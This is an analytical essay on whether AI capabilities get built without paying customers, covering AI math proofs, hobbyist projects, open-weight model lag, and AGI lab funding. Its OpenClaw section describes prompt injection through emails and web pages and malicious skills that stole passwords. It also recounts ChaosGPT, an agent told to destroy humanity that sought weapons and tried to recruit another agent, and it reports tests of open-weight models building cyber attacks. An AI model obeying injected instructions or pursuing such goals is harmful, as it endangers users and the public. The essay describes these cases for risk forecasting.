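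In 2026 the companies moved on to problems that no person had solved. In September OpenAI proved that smooth motion can break down in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, settling a famous question. It used 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In October it released 722 manuscripts at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use.

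Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

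#### What the companies say

OpenAI gives two reasons for the Navier–Stokes work. First, it wanted to test a new model. In a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It then decided to evaluate its model on all of the open ones. Second, OpenAI says in its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a major goal of its work is to "empower scientists". For the October release, OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group on how to share results with mathematicians.

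Many of the scientists did not welcome the companies' efforts. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. They object that companies treat problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. They value a solved problem mainly as a sign that people understand something better.

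Other mathematicians disagree. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians, including him, are driven mainly by the wish to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that people can work out what an AI proof means afterwards, as they have with very long human proofs. Either way, mathematicians were getting these proofs for free and some didn't want them, which suggests little demand.

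The proofs themselves may never have paying users. Kovac reports that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they ever come (*What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, 2026). The $1 million prize can't explain the effort either. Willison calculates that the whole campaign's output would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside the company knows what the internal model cost to run. And according to Howlett, the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a disputed loophole (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, 2026).

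#### Prestige or advertising?

The Navier–Stokes campaign looks a lot like one of Merton's races. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about the pair, and OpenAI's agents had a proof 88 hours after starting. OpenAI then offered to announce the results jointly and recognise the pair's priority. But according to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's complaint, OpenAI would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

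Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model. Less charitably, theHigherGeometer (2026) calls the whole contest an attempt to boost IPOs, in which companies first sell shares on the stock market. The price makes advertising a plausible motive. A minute of commercials during the Super Bowl, the American football final, cost about $16 million in 2025, and a solution to a famous problem gets attention for longer than a commercial does.

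Prestige and advertising are hard to separate because the same headline impresses mathematicians, customers and investors. The lack of care over explanations suggests that mathematicians were not the main audience. But structural biologists competing for their peers' respect rush too. Motives also differ between people within a company. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the problem had drawn Alpöge since his student days, long before Anthropic had anything to advertise.

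Letting researchers chase famous problems may also help a company hire them. Suppose it employs 100 researchers who would each cost $1 million a year, and they accept 15 per cent less because they can do work their colleagues admire. The company saves $15 million a year, as much as Willison's estimate for the whole Navier–Stokes campaign. AI researchers may value this freedom less than Stern's biologists did, but a modest discount would be enough to pay for such a campaign.

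#### Mathematics as training

The best commercial reason to teach a model mathematics is that a computer can check the answers. The developer gives the model a problem, lets it try many times, and has a program mark each attempt. Training then makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so the developer can repeat this millions of times. Code is also easy to check, and customers pay a great deal for models that write it.

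Williams suggests, reasonably, that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. But an ability that extended to coding would still be commercially useful to a company that sells coding tools.

This explains the olympiad-style problems better than it explains the Riemann hypothesis. A model learns from problems it solves some of the time, because the developer needs successes to reinforce, so it learns almost nothing from a problem it fails a million times in a row. Famous open problems are more useful as tests, particularly once a model can answer nearly every question in the existing tests, but less famous open problems would often test the same ability. Companies probably pick the famous ones for prestige and advertising, but they had a model capable of solving them because they hoped to sell the underlying skill.

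### How much of the budget claim survives?

The budget claim is false as stated. Apollo and the Large Hadron Collider were among the most expensive projects of their time, and governments paid for both without wanting to use or sell what they produced. Raising the threshold above the cost of Apollo would avoid these counterexamples, but the claim would then not rule out any AI system that a company is likely to train soon.

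A better defence is to limit the claim to private companies. Governments can raise taxes to pay for prestige, but a company that spends too much on it may lose to a rival that spends on its customers. The AI results are consistent with this narrower claim. OpenAI probably spent little on famous problems compared with the cost of developing the model, which it expected to recover through sales.

The same example shows that the narrower claim gives little protection. Once customers have paid for a general model, applying it to a task they never asked for costs only a little more. The relevant cost is the part that buyers are not already covering, which for a dangerous capability could be millions of dollars or nothing. A forecaster who instead compares the price of the whole model with the demand for proofs would conclude that nobody will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

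Sponsors who pay for prestige also have less time to lose interest in an AI training run than in a project like Apollo. Apollo needed political support for eight years before the first landing, the Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to its first beam, and Congress had six years to change its mind about the Super Collider. A company's directors might meet only once or twice during a six-month training run. If sponsors had a 10 per cent chance of losing interest in any given year, an eight-year project would have a 43 per cent chance of reaching the end, a 14-year project would have a 23 per cent chance, and a six-month training run would have a 95 per cent chance.

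People seek prestige only from achievements they can show to others, so it should give them little reason to build a capability that would disgrace them. Unfortunately, the same ability can be admirable and dangerous. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, comparing the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Yudkowsky may be wrong about what the proof implies, but mathematicians had wanted it for more than 160 years, and whoever found it was going to be famous.

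## How close to the frontier do hobbyists get?

Hobbyists don't need buyers or sponsors, so nobody can end their projects by refusing to pay. They can only do what they can afford, which in most fields keeps them far from the frontier. AI is unusual because a hobbyist can start from a model that somebody else spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing.

### Who invents without pay?

Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades studying products that people invent for their own use. *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2012) reports the first national survey of such people, based on 1,173 British adults. The survey counted anyone who had created or modified a product in their free time in the previous three years, excluding work for an employer and copies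 of things already on sale. About 6.1 per cent qualified, which implies nearly three million people in Britain. One respondent had coloured the two halves of a clock face differently to teach a child to tell the time.

In similar surveys, the share was 5.6 per cent in Canada, 5.4 per cent in Finland, 5.2 per cent in the United States, 3.7 per cent in Japan and 1.5 per cent in South Korea. Household innovators often say they needed the thing themselves, and they also mention fun, learning and helping others. Few try to protect their designs, so other people can usually copy them for free.

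Someone who makes a tool because they need it is in effect their own customer, even if no company would serve a market of one. Only inventing for fun or to learn is clearly invention without demand in the sense used here. The surveys therefore overstate how much invention happens without demand, but they show that millions of people invent things without expecting to sell them.

Hobbyists work on small budgets. According to MIT News, American consumers spent $20.2 billion a year on their own inventions, or roughly $1,700 per inventor. The total was about a third of what American companies spent on research and development for consumer products. More than 100,000 of these inventors would have to pool a year's spending to pay for one leading AI model.

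### Fusion at home

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, is among the most ambitious things amateurs do at home. They usually use a fusor, a device based on a design by Philo Farnsworth. A high voltage inside a vacuum chamber pulls nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, towards the centre, where a few collide hard enough to fuse. Some of these reactions release neutrons.

In the late 1990s Richard Hull, an American amateur, built the first fusor outside a research laboratory that achieved verified fusion, according to Popular Science's *How To Build A Home Fusion Reactor*. New Statesman reports that about two hundred people have since followed his example, drawn by curiosity, thrills and the faint possibility of solving the world's energy problems. To check their claims, Hull's website requires anyone joining its Neutron Club to provide images and full details of their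 equipment and neutron detector.

Slashdot's *Amateur Scientists Seek Fusion Reaction* noted in 2008 that home fusion reactors use more energy than they produce. Suppose a good one emits a million neutrons a second. About half of deuterium fusion reactions produce a neutron, and each reaction releases 3.65 million electronvolts on average, so the fusion power is about a millionth of a watt. If the reactor draws 300 watts from the wall, it would have to produce more than 200 million times as much power to break even.

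In December 2022, an experiment at an American government facility that had cost about $3.5 billion became the first in a laboratory to get more energy out of fusion than its lasers had delivered to the target. Because physicists already understand fusion, amateurs can produce it for a few thousand dollars, but they remain far from the energy gain that governments spend billions pursuing.

Someone who copies a trained AI model needs only the computers to run it, unlike someone with the plans for a fusion laboratory, who still has to build it.

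### Volunteers try to reproduce GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers). OpenAI sold access to the model but kept the weights private. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat service Discord to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, which became EleutherAI. Its members wanted outsiders to be able to study large models, including their dangers, and thought this work was too important to leave to a few companies.

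The volunteers had skill and time but too few chips. They first used chips that Google lent to researchers, but concluded that training a model like GPT-3 on them would take at least two years, according to VentureBeat. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also sold cloud computing, then offered its own. EleutherAI says neither side paid the other. In return for the chips, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make the finished model cheaper to run and publish its weights.

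EleutherAI's volunteers released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, after a year of chip shortages and debugging. It had 20 billion parameters, while the largest comparable models that people could already download had 13 billion, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). But it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 and came nearly two years later. Training a model takes computation roughly in proportion to its parameters multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. By this estimate, the volunteers used about 15 per cent as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

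Richer organisations soon overtook them. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022. That July an international project published another, BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer with help from some EleutherAI members. Volunteers would work without pay, but they still needed a donor to provide the chips. One such donor, CoreWeave, also stood to gain publicity for its business.

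### The hobby agents of 2023

The next group of hobbyists wrote programs around an existing model instead of training their own. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, they had written programs that let it work through a task by itself. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, used GPT-4 to divide a goal into steps. It carried out a step by searching the web or writing a file, then gave GPT-4 the result and had it choose what to do next. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, was little more than a hundred lines of code. It kept a list of tasks, did the first one and used the result to add to the list and reorder it.

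Both programs became famous among programmers, but neither worked well. They got stuck in loops, lost track of what they had done and made simple jobs complicated. GPT-4 could usually suggest a sensible next step, but its mistakes accumulated over a long series of steps.

About a week after AutoGPT came out, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested. It then posted about the bomb on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended the account, and ChaosGPT achieved none of its goals.

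Somebody set up ChaosGPT, an agent told to try to destroy humanity, almost as soon as the tools existed. No customer had asked for it, and it was apparently a stunt. Scott Alexander had this sort of person in mind when he wrote that someone might build a dangerous agent just for fun. ChaosGPT shows that forecasters can't count on a shortage of people willing to try. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, because it was harmless: GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to pursue such a goal. The same stunt with a much more capable model might do harm.

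### OpenClaw

By late 2025 models had improved enough for a hobby agent to be useful. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released one that November as a personal project. He called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot, finally OpenClaw. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps and uses a language model to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders. OpenClaw drew wide attention after a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News in late January 2026, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

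Steinberger kept going even though he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, Fortune (2026) reports, and came close to deleting the project from exhaustion. He was motivated by the "magic" of watching agents solve problems he had not programmed them to solve, such as transcribing voice messages.

OpenClaw spread faster than people learned to use it safely. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, head of security at the firm Sophos, cites research that found more than 30,000 installations exposed on the internet.

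An assistant that reads its owner's email also reads email from strangers. Language models don't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from ones hidden in a message or web page, so a stranger may be able to direct an agent that holds the owner's passwords. OpenClaw also uses plug-ins called "skills" to open files, browse the web or run commands. It decides for itself when to use them and how to combine them, so a small mistake with permissions can quickly become serious, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). Grith, a security company, cites a count of 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on offer, about 12 per cent. Some stole passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

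Meta banned OpenClaw from work devices, Cisco's security researchers called it an "absolute nightmare", and Microsoft warned that ordinary desktop computers were not built to contain its risks, according to Telecomlive's *Meet OpenClaw, the AI Agent whose founder Sam Altman has hired* (2026).

They also wanted to hire Steinberger. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached him personally, but on 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, partly for access to what he called the "latest toys". OpenClaw remained open source and now belongs to a foundation.

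At the end of August, the foundation released version 2.0, aimed more at companies. The new version added stronger barriers between the agent and the rest of the computer, permissions for different kinds of user, and records of what the agent does. By then public interest had fallen well below its March peak (Franzen, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here*, 2026), but interest among developers had not. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project (爱范儿, *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果*, 2026). In November the foundation was still trying to win over companies (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw at one*, 2026).

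#### Did demand follow the hobby?

Demand for a product like OpenClaw existed before Steinberger started it as a hobby. It was clear who would pay for an assistant that handles email and appointments, because people have long paid secretaries to do this. AI companies were also already selling agents. OpenClaw is therefore not a counterexample to the necessity claim.

Steinberger's hobby project led to better evidence about that demand, especially about how much risk people would accept. A large company that gave an error-prone agent access to its customers' files and passwords would expect lawsuits. Steinberger gave his agent away, and users took the risk themselves. Their enthusiasm for a free program doesn't prove they would pay for it, but many were probably paying for the model behind it. The installer for version 2.0 checks the user's computer for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

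One developer released an agent with broad powers and weak safeguards, tens of thousands of people installed it, and security teams responded afterwards. This order matters for forecasts about dangerous AI, because anyone who expected large companies' caution to delay such agents would have been too optimistic.

### The falling price of an old frontier

Hobbyists who train a model from scratch can match the frontier of several years ago. The best-documented example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first did not release in full for fear of misuse. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has repeatedly tried to match it for less money, which he calls "a bit of an odd obsession" in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*.

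| Date | Training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original: 168 hours on 32 Google chips | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy: 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: 12 hours on eight H100 chips | $288 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy and contributors: 3 hours on eight H100 chips | $73 |
| By March 2026 | Karpathy and contributors: 1.65 hours on eight H100 chips | $40 |

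The cost fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, according to Karpathy's figures quoted by Willison (2026). The October figure follows from Willison's (2025) price of about $24 an hour for renting the eight chips. At that price, a run matching the record of 1.65 hours reported by Apidog costs about $40. Faster chips account for part of the fall, and better software, training methods and data account for much of the rest.

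Each of these figures covers a single successful run. They leave out salaries, failed experiments and the research that showed what to do, most of which other people had paid for. The comparison also depends on how success is measured. The 2026 models had a higher average score than GPT-2 across 22 tests, but they may still be worse at particular tasks.

The cost of training GPT-2 has fallen faster recently, dropping ninefold in the 18 months before January 2026. But dozens of enthusiasts compete publicly to beat this record, and most capabilities get no such attention. If costs fell at a steady rate, a forecaster could estimate when an old capability will become affordable, but the rate for GPT-2 may be too fast for other models.

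GPT-2 is also very weak by today's standards. A few hours of training produces a model that can hold a simple conversation but is no use for breaking into a bank. The most advanced models became far more expensive over the same seven years, so falling prices alone have not brought home-made models close to the frontier.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Published models are much closer. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day a proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

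These figures grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

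All these comparisons start from the public release of the proprietary model. Companies may have reached the same level earlier in private, as Raschka notes and as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so hobbyists may be further behind the real frontier than these comparisons show.

#### Hacking

The gap seems to be wider for hacking, the dangerous capability with the best evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed like proprietary models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, its US counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came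 out and that the strongest American models were well ahead.

One of AISI's simulated attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A hobbyist could easily afford to have a model attempt it. AISI estimates that a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Neither model finished the attack on an average run, and the simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

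Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. They published this in September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could do this. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in warning about GLM-5.3, but outsiders reached a similar conclusion. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

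When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a further test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, less than the average American household inventor spends in a year.

#### Can hobbyists run these models?

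The largest published models do not fit on a home computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. The eight chips that Karpathy rents have 640 gigabytes in total, so a hobbyist could just about run Ergo on them for $24 an hour. A hobbyist could also pay a company that runs the model and charges by use.

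People who want to run models only on their own hardware have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. That delay may be acceptable to someone who wants privacy, including someone with a reason to hide what they are doing.

### Borrowed capabilities

How close hobbyists get depends mostly on where their model comes from.

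| Source of the model | Cost to the hobbyist | Distance behind the best public model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Under $100 for GPT-2's level | About seven years | There is no outside developer |
| Published weights | Free to download, then the cost of computing | About three to six months, or up to a year on a home computer | No |
| A company's online service | A subscription or a fee for each use | None | Yes |

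ChaosGPT relied on a company's online service, and so do many OpenClaw users. People who use these services get the latest public models immediately, but the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Hobbyists who run models with published weights are a few months behind but escape those controls. AISI points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can't undo the release.

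Hobbyists therefore get close to the frontier mostly because companies publish weights, usually for commercial reasons such as attracting developers or selling cloud computing. If companies had stopped publishing weights in 2022, hobbyists would probably still depend on donated chips, as EleutherAI did, and would be years behind. Weights that companies publish for their customers are also available to people with no commercial purpose.

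Many of those people do something useful with it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with "no commercial market to speak of". Both a community that wants to keep its language alive and a person with a grudge can afford to adapt technology for purposes that no large company would pay for.

So far, hobbyists have mainly given models built by others new tools, new instructions and modest extra training. No amateur is publicly known to have taken a model well beyond the abilities of the best commercial systems. Hobbyists therefore pose a limited threat to the budget claim, because somebody with buyers or a rich sponsor still has to pay for each advance at the frontier. But a few months after an advance, the claim can fail for any dangerous capability that a hobbyist could add cheaply to a published model.

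Hobbyists would also find it hard to agree on a pause like the flu researchers'. More than 900 people contributed to a single version of OpenClaw, and anyone who disagreed with a pause could copy the code and continue.

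## Did customers ask for general, autonomous AI before laboratories built it?

Hobbyists use frontier models that others paid to develop, and for years those funders were rarely customers. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when neither had anything to sell. Large numbers of buyers appeared only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These buyers wanted general models and agents much more than some forecasters had expected.

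### Before ChatGPT

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk about building AGI at a conference on San Francisco Bay. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get the invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. In 2009 Thiel had said his biggest fear was that superhuman machines would take too long to arrive. He provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hassabis's company, DeepMind, raised.

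DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games, but in January 2014 Google bought the company for $600 million.

After that, DeepMind's main customer was its owner. In 2017 it billed £54 million to companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, for services such as software to cool data centres. One Google employee told Hodson that this work was mostly publicity. DeepMind also signed agreements with four large British hospitals for a program to warn doctors when patients got worse. It was selling narrow tools while trying to build AGI, and the tools paid for only a small part of the research. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reports that DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018.

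Alphabet had several reasons to accept such losses. DeepMind's researchers might otherwise have gone to Facebook or Apple, and DeepMind's 2016 win against a champion at the board game Go was very good publicity. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Alphabet may also have expected large profits eventually, but no outside customer was asking for AGI.

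OpenAI began as a charity. Its founding statement, OpenAI (2015), describes its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and says that funders had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports that the charity received far less, with under $45 million from Elon Musk, a co-founder, and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders worked out that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The next year they hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to Sam Altman's testimony in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*.

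This is good evidence for a modest version of the budget claim. Rich people who shared OpenAI's aim would give enough to fund a serious laboratory, but not enough to pay for the computing its founders thought they needed.

OpenAI's founders therefore looked for investors. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion (Fortune, 2019). They still had no customers in mind. Altman said publicly that year that OpenAI had no plans to earn revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. These investments are not evidence of demand as defined here, because nobody could say who would pay or for what.

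Some insiders thought that customers would be a distraction. In a January 2018 email, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, advised Musk that becoming a business might attract investment but that building a product would "steal focus". The email is among the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

#### Was there demand all along?

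A defender of the necessity claim can answer that AGI always had potential buyers, even if its builders ignored them. Employers pay people to think, and would pay for a machine that did the same work for less. Keep the Future Human, an essay opposing the race to AGI, argues that this is why companies now pursue AGI. A business might not spend thousands of dollars a year on a tool that makes a worker more productive, but it would spend that much to replace the worker.

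The defender is right that demand for AGI existed before the product, because anyone in 2010 could have named employers as the future buyers. AGI is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that a capability won't be built without demand. The laboratories' history is stronger evidence against the premise that only buyers cover the cost. Donors, a parent company and investors paid for years of work, eventually spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

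At least one customer had asked earlier. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI, partly for new military abilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the initiative failed even by its own standards. The government wanted intelligent machines and did not get them despite its spending, which counts against the claim that demand is enough to get a capability built.

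### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT before deciding how to charge for it. Altman said in December 2022 that the company would have to make money from it "somehow at some point", because the computing costs were "eye-watering". OpenAI's revenue that year was $28 million, according to Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*. By August 2023, its monthly revenue was nearly three times its revenue for all of 2022. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than a thousand times the quarterly average in 2022.

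The number of users has grown just as dramatically, but it is a worse measure of demand. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of them pay nothing. According to AI Directory, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users early in the year, of whom just over 50 million, or about one in 18, were subscribers. Many people also use generative AI lightly. A study from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

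Businesses are better evidence of demand because they pay. In early 2026 OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users. It also had 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, its programming agent, more than triple the number at the start of the year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by November most of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses. Its rival Anthropic had done even better with businesses, largely by selling coding tools.

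The companies still spend more than they earn from customers. The table shows each company's estimated spending, which is its revenue plus its loss, and the share of that spending that revenue covered.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Share of spending covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2017 | £54 million | £302 million | 15% |
| DeepMind, 2018 | £103 million | £470 million | 18% |
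| OpenAI, 2022 | $28 million | About $540 million | 5% |
| OpenAI, 2024 (forecast) | $3.7 billion | $5 billion | 43% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion | 43% to 48% |

The shares are rough because the companies did not all measure losses in the same way. The 2024 figures, from Fortune (2024), exclude stock-based pay. Hodson puts DeepMind's 2017 loss at £282 million, slightly below Bloomberg's figure. The range for 2026 reflects two reports a few weeks apart. The later one is Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

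Four years after ChatGPT's release, investors were still paying about half of OpenAI's costs. The strongest form of the demand argument relies on competition for revenue, which has little force while investors provide this much money.

Customers will have more influence over what laboratories build if investors become stricter, which may be happening. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the slowdown to the company's latest model. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, while Anthropic, which has lost far less money, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. But the customers who now matter most are businesses that want agents.

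### How well did the forecasts of specialised tools do?

The best test of whether AI can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

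The index measures ability, but it also gives some evidence of demand, since a client had paid for every project. It doesn't show what those clients would pay for an agent that fails more than half the time. Someone has to check the agent's work and may still have to hire a professional.

| Forecast | What buyers would want | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument that people are already cheap | Human workers, with little need for AGI | Businesses spend billions on general models | Wrong about demand for such systems |
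| Drexler, 2019 | Task-focused services, with no need for AGI agents | One general model often supplies many services, but there is no visible market for open-ended goals | Partly right |
| *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, 2022 | Small models distilled for particular jobs | General models and agents earn most of the leading laboratories' revenue | Wrong about demand, undecided about risk |
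| Gwern | Agents in preference to tools | Programming agents have spread quickly | Right so far |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026 | Specialists in preference to generalists | General models still lead | Too early to judge |

Whether Drexler was right depends on how broadly one reads "service". Developers built general systems and applied them to particular tasks, but a programming agent told to fix a bug is still a service in his sense. His narrower claim, that customers have no use for an AI with open-ended goals, has held up.

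The 2022 post was more clearly wrong. Companies do sell small models, and customers use them where speed or price matters most. But small models did not remove the demand for larger models and agents, which was strong within about three years.

General models sold so well because they can do many tasks that are each too small to justify a specialised tool. Suppose a company has 200 routine tasks, each worth $5,000 a year to automate, and a specialised tool for each would cost $20,000 a year to build and maintain. None of the 200 tools is worth buying, but a general model that can do half the tasks is worth $500,000 a year. Forecasters who considered one task at a time could easily conclude that specialised tools would win, because for any single large task they might, but these forecasters overlooked all the small tasks.

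*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the same effect as a ladder of generality. Each step up reduces the work a programmer must do to get a computer to perform a new task. Narayanan and Kapoor were nevertheless doubtful about agents. They thought the gap between what AI could do and what it could do reliably had been a major barrier to useful ones, and they expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

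Agents became useful sooner than a reader of that essay would have guessed, at least in programming. The forecast about the economy will take much longer to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt.

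We can't tell from these results whether demand is necessary. The people who expected specialised tools assumed that companies would build what customers wanted, and after 2022 companies largely did, but the forecasters were wrong about what customers wanted. Someone who believes that nothing gets built without buyers could still have predicted general agents by noticing how many employers would pay for them, and someone who rejects that belief could have made the same mistake about customers. A forecaster who says "nobody will want this" therefore needs a good record of judging both demand and what happens without it, and forecasters have a poor record of judging demand for AI.

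### Why did people start without customers?

In their letters, the founders repeatedly expressed fear that someone else would develop AI first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk agreed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence and wrote that "action should follow belief". In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that they all feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and added that they did not want Musk to be able to create one either.

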